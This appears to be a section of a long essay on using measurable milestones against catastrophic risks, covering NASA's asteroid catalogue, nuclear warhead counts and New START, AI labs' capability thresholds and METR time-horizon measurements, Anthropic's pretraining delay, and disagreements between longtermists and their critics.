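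### Finding asteroids

NASA told Congress in 1998 that it would try to find 90% of the near-Earth objects more than 1 kilometre across within ten years. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's, and an impact by one this large could affect the whole world. NASA reached the target in 2010, about two years late, according to I-Connect007's *NASA Approves Asteroid Hunting Space Telescope to Continue Development*. Astronomers have kept looking since then, and NASA lists 874 asteroids of this size as found. It estimates that about 50 remain, so the catalogue is about 95% complete.

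In 2005 Congress set a harder target of finding 90% of the objects at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. There are about 25,000 of these. NASA had found about 7,800 when it conceded that it would probably miss the deadline, because its mostly ground-based telescopes were finding only about 500 more a year.

NASA missed the deadline. The Washington Times (2026) reported that NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, said in February 2026 that astronomers had located about 40% of the asteroids. Inside Outer Space reports that the chairman of a House subcommittee gave NASA's estimate as 44% at a hearing. NASA's counts of 11,373 found and about 14,000 remaining work out at 45%. More than five years after the deadline, NASA is about halfway to the target. It needs roughly 11,500 more discoveries, which would take 23 years at 500 a year.

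To speed up the search, NASA is building a space telescope called NEO Surveyor, which will look for the heat that asteroids give off. A shortage of money pushed the planned launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, though NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026) now gives September 2027 as the earliest launch date. According to Mainzer (2023), the telescope's main aim is to find the majority of these objects in a five-year survey. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2025) expects it to take 10 to 12 years of operation to reach 90%. That would be between 2037 and 2039, at least 17 years late.

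Like a British carbon budget, the 2005 target came before anyone had the means to meet it. It was still useful because it showed how far behind NASA was. NASA's Office of Inspector General noted in 2014 that astronomers had found only 24% of the objects, and in 2020 it recommended that NASA work with lawmakers to get more funding.

### Why asteroids suit milestones

A percentage target requires an estimate of the total, including undiscovered asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the total from how often new surveys find asteroids that are already known. Suppose a new survey finds 200 large asteroids, and 190 of them are already in the catalogue. If the survey was equally likely to see any large asteroid, the catalogue is about 95% complete. The true figure is lower if the missing asteroids are harder to see, perhaps because they are darker, but astronomers can study that problem too.

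Each discovery also removes a known part of the uncertainty. Let p be the chance that a particular asteroid hits Earth in the next century and D the damage it would do. The expected damage from asteroids that nobody has found is

p₁D₁ + p₂D₂ + p₃D₃ + …

with one term for each of them. When astronomers find an asteroid and work out its orbit, they can nearly always rule out an impact for decades ahead, and its term leaves the sum. Bigger asteroids do more damage and are easier to find, so the largest terms tend to go first. NASA expects that completing the catalogue of objects over 140 metres would remove 99% of the risk to people from an asteroid that nobody saw coming.

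"Remove" is a loose word here, because finding an asteroid almost always shows that it was never going to hit us. Ord distinguishes between lowering a risk and discovering that it was lower all along. The catalogue makes people safer only if it includes an asteroid that is on course to hit and somebody can then do something about it. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its path, but Fast admitted in the same warning that no deflection system is ready to use. For a smaller asteroid, people could at least evacuate the area.

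The two targets also differ in their relevance to existential risk. Mainzer says the impact of an object just over 140 metres across would cause severe regional damage, but this would not end civilisation. For a longtermist, most of the benefit came from finding the larger asteroids, and NASA had found 90% of those by 2010. The second target, which is slow and expensive, is easier to justify by the lives it could save in a regional disaster than by its effect on existential risk.

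Even the larger asteroids were never among the greatest dangers. On Ord's estimates, AI is 100,000 times more likely than an asteroid to cause an existential catastrophe this century. This programme's success shows that milestones can work very well against a catastrophic risk. But it succeeded partly because asteroids follow predictable orbits and don't react to being watched, whereas the larger risks come from people and what they build.

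### Counting nuclear warheads

One of Barak's examples of a proxy was the number of nuclear warheads, which has changed enough to test the idea. It peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and had fallen by more than 80%, to 12,187, at the beginning of 2026, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). If the risk had fallen in proportion, it would now be a little over a sixth of what it was in 1986.

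But whether the number of warheads is still falling depends on which ones people count. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armed conflict and arms control, supplies the figures for deployed warheads and for those on high alert, which crews could launch very quickly.

| Warheads at the beginning of 2026 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| All warheads | 12,187 |
| Retired and waiting for dismantlement | 2,442 |
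| Available for use | 9,745 |
| Deployed with operational forces | 4,012 |
| On high alert | 2,100–2,200 |

The total is falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use reached its lowest point, 9,272, in 2017 and has risen every year since. Whether the world's arsenal is shrinking or growing therefore depends on which warheads are counted. SIPRI expects the total to start rising soon too, as countries build new warheads faster than they dismantle old ones.

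### After New START

For 15 years the two largest nuclear powers also had a proper milestone. The New START treaty, which came into force in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Both met the limits by the February 2018 deadline. They exchanged data and inspected each other's bases, so each had good reason to believe the other's numbers.

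Under the treaty's counting rules, the United States declared 1,419 deployed warheads on 662 missiles and bombers in March 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. The Washington Times (2026), reporting SIPRI's findings, puts the American total at about 1,700. Part of the difference is that the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, and left out about 100 shorter-range bombs in Europe.

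Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. No treaty now limits Russia's or the United States' strategic weapons, and neither country has a right to inspect the other's. According to The Washington Times, their stockpiles stayed about the same size in 2025, but SIPRI thinks both countries' modernisation programmes will probably enlarge them. China's arsenal is growing faster than any other country's. Defence Industry Europe reports SIPRI's estimate that even if China had more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, it would have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States has now.

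The treaty shows that governments can agree on a numerical limit, meet it on time and prove it. It also shows that such a milestone depends on continued cooperation. Astronomers will keep their asteroid catalogue even if Congress loses interest, but the United States and Russia lost both the limit and much of their ability to verify it.

### Whether fewer warheads mean less risk

The risk from nuclear war depends on how likely a war is and how bad it would be. The number of warheads affects how bad it would be, but some reductions may help more than others. Suppose 2,000 explosions would be enough for the worst possible outcome. (Nobody knows the real figure, or whether there is one.) The fall from 70,000 warheads to 12,000 would then have left that outcome possible, while a cut from 3,000 to 1,000 would prevent it. The gradual cuts that Barak favours could take decades to reach the reductions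 that matter most.

The number of warheads is a much worse guide to how likely a war is. Many historians consider the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the closest the world has come to nuclear war, and there were fewer than half as many warheads then as in 1986. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. In 1995, when the number of warheads had been falling for almost a decade, Russian officers alerted President Yeltsin to what turned out to be a Norwegian research rocket. The outcome in these cases depended on how people interpreted a warning and how long they had to think about it.

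Some simple arithmetic makes the difference clearer. The yearly chance of a war by mistake is roughly

serious false alarms per year × chance that each one leads to a launch

Suppose a serious false alarm happens every ten years and each has a 1% chance of leading to a launch. The chance of war is then 0.1% a year, or nearly 10% over a century. Destroying half the warheads would not change how often false alarms happen or how likely each is to lead to a launch. Giving leaders a day to decide instead of ten minutes might cut the 1% to 0.1%, which would lower the chance of war over a century to about 1%.

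Dismantling every retired US and Russian warhead would cut the total in the table by 20% without changing the danger of a launch by mistake. Taking all weapons off high alert might reduce that danger a great deal, but the total would still be 12,187.

Negotiators still prefer to count warheads, partly because inspectors can look at a missile and see how many it carries. A country that has taken its missiles off alert could put them back within hours or days, and some strategists worry that a rush to do so during a crisis would look like preparation for an attack. Inspectors also can't verify how a president would behave in an emergency.

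Warhead numbers and the risk of nuclear war may also have fallen together because the Cold War ended. Its end probably made a deliberate war less likely, and it let both sides dismantle weapons they no longer thought they needed. It is a hidden cause, like the rich parents in the school example, so someone who looked only at the trend would overestimate how much dismantling another thousand warheads would reduce the risk. At very low numbers, further cuts could even be dangerous, because a country with few weapons may fear losing all of them in a surprise attack and decide to fire first.

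One reply is that talks about warheads may also make misunderstandings less likely, because inspectors visit each other's bases and officials meet every few months. That seems plausible to me, but the benefit comes from the negotiation, and the number of warheads would reflect it only by accident.

The count reflects newer dangers even less. A SIPRI chapter on nuclear forces describes growing uncertainty about how far countries are building AI into their nuclear command systems. Such a system might catch a false alarm or cause one. Barak's proxy is therefore a reasonable measure of how destructive a war could be, but it misses most of what determines whether a war will happen.

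### Capability thresholds for AI

AI companies base their milestones on dangerous abilities that a future model may reach, rather than on good results to achieve by a certain date. They promise to have safeguards ready when a model reaches one of these abilities. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

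A company using such a framework describes an ability in advance, such as giving serious help to someone with a basic scientific education who wants to make a biological weapon. It tests each new model for that ability. If the model has it, or the company can't rule it out, the company must add stronger protections before going further. These might include filters that block dangerous requests and better security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model.

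People can accept this rule without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. Even someone who thinks the danger is remote can accept it, since it requires nothing until a model has the ability. But the company has to recognise when it has reached the threshold, and its safeguards have to work.

The companies have revised their frameworks several times. In 2025 OpenAI reduced its four levels of risk to two, "High" and "Critical", and said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI's change shows that each company can move the thresholds it sets, whereas the size of an asteroid is fixed.

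The threshold that matters most in late 2026 concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In 2025 Anthropic defined a "dramatic acceleration" in terms of effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better methods. One year's growth had to equal two years at the average rate between 2018 and early 2024, or about a thousandfold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the version that took effect in July 2026. It has two conditions:

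- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The cause is plausibly AI doing the research, and not faster growth in computing power or other resources.

No test of a single model could settle this. Suppose progress is 2.2 times as fast as before, and faster growth in computing power alone would have made it 1.3 times as fast. AI and everything else then account for a factor of about 1.7. Careful people could disagree about whether the second condition holds, and also about the 2.2, because there is no agreed unit of progress.

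In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works for METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She relied on her colleagues' report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though she hadn't worked on it or seen the full version. METR had unusually good access for an outside organisation and could publish its overall conclusions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Even the people who saw all the evidence were very unsure how to combine it.

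So the company and an informed outsider disagreed about whether a threshold was close or already crossed, and the public couldn't see most of the evidence. Counting asteroids over a kilometre wide doesn't involve this kind of dispute or hidden evidence.

### Abilities that are getting harder to measure

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks whose answers a program can check.

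The full title of that report adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that models become able to do most of the tasks they are tested on. In January 2026 METR (2026) had already admitted that its set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. It had to find longer tasks and measure how long they take people. That is easy for a ten-minute task, but paying even a few skilled programmers to try a task of several days is expensive, and some of them will fail.

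*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than other skilled people by about as much as people normally differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

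An error of a factor of 2.3 is small enough to show a trend, but it makes it hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose a company promised stronger safeguards once a model reached a time horizon of 40 hours, and the same error applied to METR's figure of 27 hours. The true value could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, so the model might be far below the threshold or well past it. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so the company could bring in its safeguards four months late without anyone having made an obvious mistake.

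The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A more basic problem is that checkable tasks may not be the ones that matter. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises METR's work on tasks that require judgement. Models designed new tests of AI, but the METR staff who scored them considered none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so this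 gap may not last.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) says he thinks the gap between tests and real work is already enormous. He compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete with data from inside two companies about real research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison isn't entirely fair to METR, because Naam extrapolated some of the horizons from a different set of scores. But even if he overstates the gap by a factor of five, a threshold based on benchmarks would be crossed long before the same threshold based on real work.

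In practice, evaluators combine the scores with judgement. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) concluded that it was substantially better than an earlier model at checkable tasks. METR relied mainly on one coding challenge and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview. It thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain. This is a sensible way to reach a decision, but it is far from a milestone that anyone can check.

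A time horizon indicates the risk of catastrophe only if two links hold. Success on software tasks has to predict whether AI can do real research, and that ability has to make a catastrophe more likely. Statisticians would want past cases before they accepted the time horizon as a surrogate for catastrophe. Some cases exist for the first link, since companies can watch what their models do at work, but there are none for the second.

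### Six weeks and two or three days

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and people can put a date on when it starts. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but wants companies to slow down enough to develop AI safely. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the passage about the delay, in which Amodei says that no incident prompted it. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights.

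In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. By that estimate, each day of delay postpones them by about an hour and a half.

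The difference is so large because Anthropic is delaying a training run, not its research. Researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, and the run that starts in January can use what they find. Other companies have not agreed to wait.

Lifland compares this with waiting periods, in which a company can't use a new model to improve later ones until some time has passed. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait for each new frontier model, and Amodei has suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days.

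| Step | Median delay in the AI Futures Project's model |
| --- | --- |
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, once | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

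The 14-day wait is a third as long as the pretraining delay but has several times the effect, because it repeats with every model and holds up the research itself. The estimates assume that companies keep to the waiting period throughout the acceleration, and Lifland says they are highly uncertain.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because the delay may use up a good part of Anthropic's lead and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives.

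Postponing that date was not the main purpose, however. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects that include alignment. If they find a serious flaw before January, the delay will have been worth far more than three days. The delay might also encourage other companies to do the same, which is how Amodei hopes Anthropic will influence the industry. But he also writes that a company has more influence when it is in the lead, so a delay could also reduce Anthropic's influence.

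Outsiders should eventually be able to learn whether Anthropic waited until January, but nobody will be able to observe the 2 to 3 days, because that would require comparing this world with one in which it didn't wait. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September, after earlier temporary slowdowns, that companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and should use the extra time to build serious controls. The length of a delay is easy to verify, but how well a company used it is harder to judge and probably matters more.

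Amodei's proposed law would return to thresholds. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the law would slow development by blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Lifland agrees that governments should have the power to block models, but he expects disputed judgement calls because nobody knows much about assessing these risks. His group prefers to limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

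Inspectors could check such a limit more easily than a claim that a model is safe. But it would have some of the weaknesses of a limit on warheads. As researchers find more efficient methods, they can do more with the same chips, so a limit that slowed them down in 2027 might barely slow them down in 2029. If methods became twice as efficient every year, regulators would have to measure that gain and halve the limit every year to keep its effect the same.

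## Where longtermists and critics agree and disagree

People who disagree about how much the distant future matters often support the same asteroid surveys, arms treaties and AI safety research. In his essay explaining why he isn't a longtermist, Barak calls seed banks, asteroid monitoring, pathogen research, vaccine platforms and nuclear disarmament "essential activities", and few longtermists would disagree.

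### Different reasons for the same work

One reader of Barak's LessWrong post thought real longtermists would agree with most of it, except the claim that a tiny chance of saving all future lives is worth more than saving people now. The reader saw that claim as a simplification that gets people interested. Barak replied that it would end the conversation for many people. He also relayed a joke about the original essay, that anyone who explains at length why they reject longtermism must be closer to it than nine in ten people.

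Another reader argued that future people have no moral weight until they exist, and that what counts is the wish of people alive today for the world to go on, mostly for their children and grandchildren. If every generation wants this for the next, humanity can last a very long time without anybody planning further ahead. Barak liked this answer very much. The argument supports short-term goals without relying on feedback, but it works badly against a danger that takes centuries to build up, because each generation could leave the problem to a later one.

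Scott Alexander (2022), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reached a similar conclusion from within effective altruism, a movement that includes many prominent longtermists. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* he wrote that longtermists and "thoughtful short-termists" rarely differ in practice. He cited a forecast that gave a 10% chance of AI transforming the world by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If such AI might kill everyone, people under 50 have reason to fear for their own lives, whether or not they care about the far future. Neel Nanda, whose interpretability team later adopted proxy tasks, had made almost the same argument shortly before.

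To make the two sides disagree, Alexander had to invent a choice. Suppose you could either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain, or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that kills all ten billion people alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the options are equally good for the present generation:

1 billion × 0.1 = 10 billion × 0.01 = 100 million lives

A longtermist would prevent the war rather than lift a billion people out of poverty, because the war would also keep every later generation from existing. But nobody can guarantee that many people a way out of poverty, and Alexander doubted that such choices come up often.

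### MacAskill's reply

MacAskill commented on Alexander's essay that he wasn't convinced. He thought that even if people focused on the near term and people focused on the long term now agree on what to do, their agreement was fragile, because new evidence or a lot more money could end it. He preferred to promote the goal he believed in rather than a means of reaching it.

He gave two examples of how campaigning for a means to an end can backfire. If people who care about animals encourage others to eat less meat for their health, some may switch from beef to chicken, and it takes many chickens to replace one cow. Environmentalists campaigned against nuclear power in the 1970s, and many still oppose it although it is a good source of clean energy. Any sub-goal carries this risk, since people can keep pursuing it after it stops helping.

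MacAskill described three ways in which a campaign about existential risk alone could go wrong:

- People might make AI safe but neglect the danger that somebody uses it to fix bad values in place permanently.
- People who don't care about later generations might decide that AI's benefits to themselves outweigh a small risk, and try to speed it up.
- AI progress might slow down for ten years, and people who had joined out of fear for their own lives might lose interest.

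AI progress has sped up since 2022, so the last of these hasn't happened. The worry about people who want AI sooner has become more relevant.

### Hilton's case for convergence

Sam Hilton's planning guide recommends targets no more than about 30 years ahead. He has also collected reasons why the best work for the present and the best work for the distant future might be the same. He claimed only that such an overlap wouldn't be surprising, and admitted that the case felt "a bit contrived".

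One reason is the need for feedback. If only a small range of projects can produce evidence that they work, people with very different aims will have to choose from that range.

Another reason comes from a thought experiment in which someone makes the best plan they can for the next trillion years, then ignores the last 90% of that period and plans again. The new plan will probably be identical. Hilton suggests repeating this until the plan changes, and he wouldn't be surprised if the 100-year plan resembled the trillion-year one. Detailed plans also cover much less than a human lifetime, so even someone who cares only about people alive today should want society to be in a strong position 25 years from now.

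He also says that, on Ord's estimate, the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe is roughly 32 times the average person's yearly chance of dying from malaria.

A reader objected to most of these points. The reader accepted the comparison of the sizes of the risks but doubted that anyone can reduce existential risk cheaply enough to compete with malaria nets if only present lives count. By Hilton's figures, if a donation would cut malaria deaths by 1%, the same money would have to cut existential risk by about 0.03% to save as many people alive today. Nobody can check whether a donation reduced existential risk by that much, though a malaria charity can check its own effect on deaths.

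Hilton also argued that governments are so short-sighted that anyone who looks further ahead will find neglected problems. The reader replied that this shows only that governments have poor near-term priorities. Better near-term priorities might still differ from a longtermist's. Similarly, two people can agree that society should be in a strong position in 25 years and disagree about what that means. A longtermist might want institutions that can manage AI for centuries, while someone else might want better hospitals.

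Some economists recommend faster growth to benefit both the present and the future. The reader expected growth to increase AI's capabilities more than its safety. On feedback, the reader raised the problem of cluelessness.

Hilton quoted the philosopher Peter Singer, who suggested that helping people out of poverty and into education may be as good for the future as almost anything else. The reader thought this went against common sense, because someone who wants to help the poorest countries wouldn't expect the best method to be helping people in rich ones.

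Hilton answered from his experience in British politics, where he had worked in a coalition of people with near-term and long-term concerns who all wanted less short-sighted government. Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps to start charities, had ranked better government planning for risks such as pandemics very high on near-term grounds alone. These cases show that some projects are good for both near-term and long-term aims, but they don't establish the much stronger claim that any project is the best for both.

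### Suspicious convergence

Gregory Lewis, another writer on effective altruism, warned against that stronger claim, which he called "surprising and suspicious convergence". Suppose you rank 100 projects by their benefits in this century, and again by their benefits over the next million years. If the two rankings are unrelated, there is a 1% chance the same project comes first in both. The rankings are probably related, so the chance is higher, but a person who changes their aim and finds that their favourite project is still the best should suspect that they haven't really compared it with the alternatives.

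A reader of Alexander's essay applied this to existential risk. Someone who starts to value all future generations cares about vastly more people than before, so it would be odd if their priorities stayed the same.

We should expect some overlap on extinction within the next few decades, though, because a single event would kill everyone alive and prevent everyone later from being born. Suspicion is more reasonable when people claim that both sides should also choose the same projects to address that risk. For example, two people can both work on pandemics while one concentrates on the most likely outbreaks and the other on the rare one that could kill everybody.

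### Minimal and expansive longtermism

How much longtermists and their critics disagree also depends on which kind of longtermism is true. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out that the usual argument for strong longtermism establishes much less than many of its supporters believe.

| | Minimal longtermism | Expansive longtermism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What improves the far future | Perhaps only work on risks from technology, such as AI and engineered pathogens | A very wide variety of things |
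| Whose decisions depend on it | Philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers | Nearly everyone's, in nearly every choice |
| How much money it calls for | Perhaps less than 2% of world income | Possibly more than half of world income |

On the expansive view, even your choice of breakfast matters. A cheaper breakfast leaves you with more savings, which slightly raises economic growth, and growth affects the far future. Greaves and Tarsney find this argument suggestive but inconclusive. It would also be hard to act on, because they don't know whether faster growth would raise or lower existential risk.

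Their calculation about money shows how far apart the two views are. They assume that each doubling of spending brings the same benefit, so the value of an extra dollar falls as spending rises. The world now spends about 0.001% of its income on reducing existential risk, and giving every person $500 a year would take 4%. Let R be the number of times more good an extra dollar does if it goes to reducing existential risk rather than to people who live on $500 a year. The best ratio of spending on existential risk to spending on everything else is then

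R × 0.001% / 4% = R / 4,000

If R is 10, the world should spend about 0.25% of its income on existential risk. If R is 10,000, it should spend 71%, leaving each person about $3,600 a year to live on. Greaves and Tarsney report that some longtermists think R is 10 or less and others think it is 10,000 or more.

Barak would probably have little objection to the 0.25% figure. He criticizes putting abstract calculations ahead of living people, and the 71% figure comes from that kind of calculation. Greaves and Tarsney also say that if only the minimal view is true, "existential risk" is a more informative label than "longtermism", which is close to Alexander's advice.

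### What still divides them

Barak thinks it makes no difference whether extinction is twice as bad as the death of half the world or "a zillion times" worse, since everyone would want to prevent it either way. But how much worse extinction is can change which sub-goal people choose. Raising a pandemic's death toll from 80% to 81% of humanity adds about 80 million deaths, and so does raising it from 99% to 100%. Somebody who counts only present lives should put equal effort into preventing either increase, while a longtermist should put far more into saving the last 1%.

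The size of the future also affects when people should stop working to reduce extinction risk. A 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction over 30 years averages out to about 270,000 deaths a year, fewer than malaria causes. A person who counts only present lives might reasonably switch to working on malaria at that point. A longtermist would carry on, and would also want the risk to stay low long after everyone now alive has died.

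The two sides also disagree about whether a sub-goal should help people now. Barak wrote in 2022 that work on long-term risks can succeed only through advances with clear uses. In the same essay he defended basic science, which often has no practical use for years, and asked only that its progress "should be measured somehow". He therefore seems to strongly prefer present benefits but require only evidence of progress. Barak and Edelman show the same preference in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, where they favour research on provably secure software because it would stop human hackers as well as a hostile AI.

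Greaves and Tarsney argue that governments and donors already support many projects with large present benefits, so another million dollars for education may achieve less than a million for something that helps hardly anyone today. They make exceptions for neglected work, such as improving health systems in the many countries that fall short of minimum international standards. Better systems would help patients now and could also detect a dangerous pandemic early.

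The sharpest moral disagreement is over how much present harm future benefits can justify. Barak wants work for the future to "first do no harm" to living people. *Towards a Weaker Longtermism* argues that strong longtermism, taken to the extreme, could justify almost any atrocity for a tiny reduction in risk, and proposes giving the near and distant future about equal weight. One reader replied that people could misuse any important aim this way, even better school lunches, and that we reject atrocities because they almost never bring the promised benefits. Another answered that school lunches could never seem to justify torturing hundreds of thousands of people, while the benefits longtermists describe have no clear upper limit. The second reader seems right, which gives longtermists a good reason to accept firm moral limits that don't depend on calculating benefits.

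A point Ord once made in a talk shows that giving the present and the distant future equal weight could mean either splitting money equally between them or valuing benefits to them equally. Suppose a refuge scores 10 for the distant future and 0 for the present, malaria nets score 0 and 10, and disease surveillance scores 8 for both. Somebody who splits their money equally between the refuge and the nets gets 5 for each. Somebody who values the two scores equally should spend everything on surveillance and get 8 for each. Projects that help both the present and the distant future therefore look much better if the scores are valued equally than under strong longtermism, under which the refuge is still the best choice.

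The costs longtermists actually propose are small. A reader of *Towards a Weaker Longtermism* noted that Ord's rough target for spending on existential risk is 0.1% of world income, or about $12 per person a year. People can argue about whether that money would do more good elsewhere, but spending it is not comparable to committing an atrocity.

### A refuge

Consider a shelter in which 10,000 people could survive a catastrophe that killed everyone else. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a catastrophe this century, and a 50% chance that the shelter would work. For people alive now, it saves an average of

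1/1,000 × 1/2 × 10,000 = 5 lives

If only present lives count, it would be hard to defend spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the shelter. But if the survivors rebuilt civilisation and only 100 billion more people were ever born, the average benefit would rise to 50 million lives. A longtermist should therefore build the shelter and someone who counts only present lives should not, even if they agree on every probability.

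Barak's demand for evidence would not rule out the shelter, because a crew could live in it for two years to test the air and food systems. He already supports seed banks, which have a similar purpose. He would more likely doubt that the shelter was worth the money, since it would probably help no one in the next few decades.

Research on how to feed people after a disaster that destroys most crops is a compromise between longtermists and their critics. A reader of Alexander's essay cited estimates that this research is very good value even if only people alive today are counted. It could save billions of lives after a disaster that humanity would survive anyway, and might also help after a worse one. A longtermist who built the shelter would still want to fund this research, though neither the shelter nor the research would be much use against a hostile AI.

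### A fund for later generations

Another option, known as patient philanthropy, is to save money and let people in the future decide how to spend it. Greaves and Tarsney think it very plausible that some extra saving of this kind would be an improvement, since donors now invest very little on such long timescales.

Suppose a fund grows by 3% a year after inflation, and that doing a given amount of good becomes 2% more expensive each year as the world gets richer. After 100 years, each dollar has become about 19, while the price of doing good has risen about sevenfold. The fund can then do

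1.03¹⁰⁰ / 1.02¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7

times as much good as the money would have done at the start. However, if there is also a 1% chance each year that a government seizes the fund or its managers waste it, the fund has only a 37% chance of lasting the century. The average falls to 0.97, slightly worse than giving the money away now.

The fund appeals to longtermists because the donor doesn't have to predict what people will need in a hundred years, though the donor does have to trust the managers. Anyone can check the fund's balance each day, but a high balance doesn't show that the managers will spend it well. People in need today would also go without the money, which makes the fund a purer test of whether people today should bear costs for the future.

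Barak has not ruled out long-term planning. In the discussion of his LessWrong post, he doubted that people can predict the effects of their actions more than a couple of decades ahead, but he added that Harvard, which is more than 350 years old, tries to manage its endowment for the indefinite future. He would prefer an endowment that pays for teaching every year to a fund that pays out nothing for a century, because people could see whether the endowment was still serving its purpose.

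Longtermists disagree among themselves about whether to spend money now or save it for later. A longtermist who expects AI to transform the world within ten years has little reason to save for 2126. If the transformation goes badly, nobody will be left to spend the money, and if it goes well, people may hardly need it. That longtermist should spend the money on AI safety now, as a critic worried about AI would.

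### Theory with no early results

Now suppose a team wants to develop a mathematical theory of how AI systems form goals, and expects to have nothing to show for ten years. It puts its chance of success at 5%. There is a 30% chance that dangerous AI will arrive late enough for the theory to help, and in that case the theory would lower the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points. For the 8 billion people alive now, the project saves an average of

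0.05 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 8 billion = 12 million lives

Both sides should fund the project if they believe these numbers, however much they value future generations. They would disagree about whether to believe the 5%. A longtermist may accept a careful estimate from people who know the subject. Barak would object that nobody can check the estimate, and that the team could still be saying 5% after nine years.

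He isn't against theory, since he did theoretical computer science and counts mathematical questions among the short-term problems he recommends. He would probably ask the team to find a smaller theorem it could prove in the first year. If it couldn't find one, he would put the money into something else. Richard Ngo and John Wentworth, who want more fundamental research on AI, would worry that this rule pushes the team back towards easy problems.

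AI may soon make such cases rarer. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), one of Barak's later essays, describes an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old geometry conjecture, with a 125-page summary of its reasoning. If a team can state its question precisely, a model may be able to answer it without a ten-year wait, but somebody still has to choose a question whose answer would make AI safer.

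### Barak since 2022

Barak, who now works on AI safety at OpenAI as well as at Harvard, has come to treat the danger as much closer. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025), he expected AI to reach "AGI level" in technical ability within two to four years. He wanted companies to spend a fixed, sufficiently high share of their computing power on safety from then on, because he expected no pause between the arrival of AI that can do expert research and its use in dangerous settings.

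In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), he wrote that actions in the next few years would have outsize effects. He argued that competition alone won't bring enough investment in safety, partly because some unlikely but severe risks are slow to appear and expensive even to estimate. He therefore asked companies to overinvest in safety. This goes further than his 2022 essay, in which he doubted that anyone could act directly on a risk before finding something to measure. The two positions are consistent if the extra money goes first to finding better measurements.

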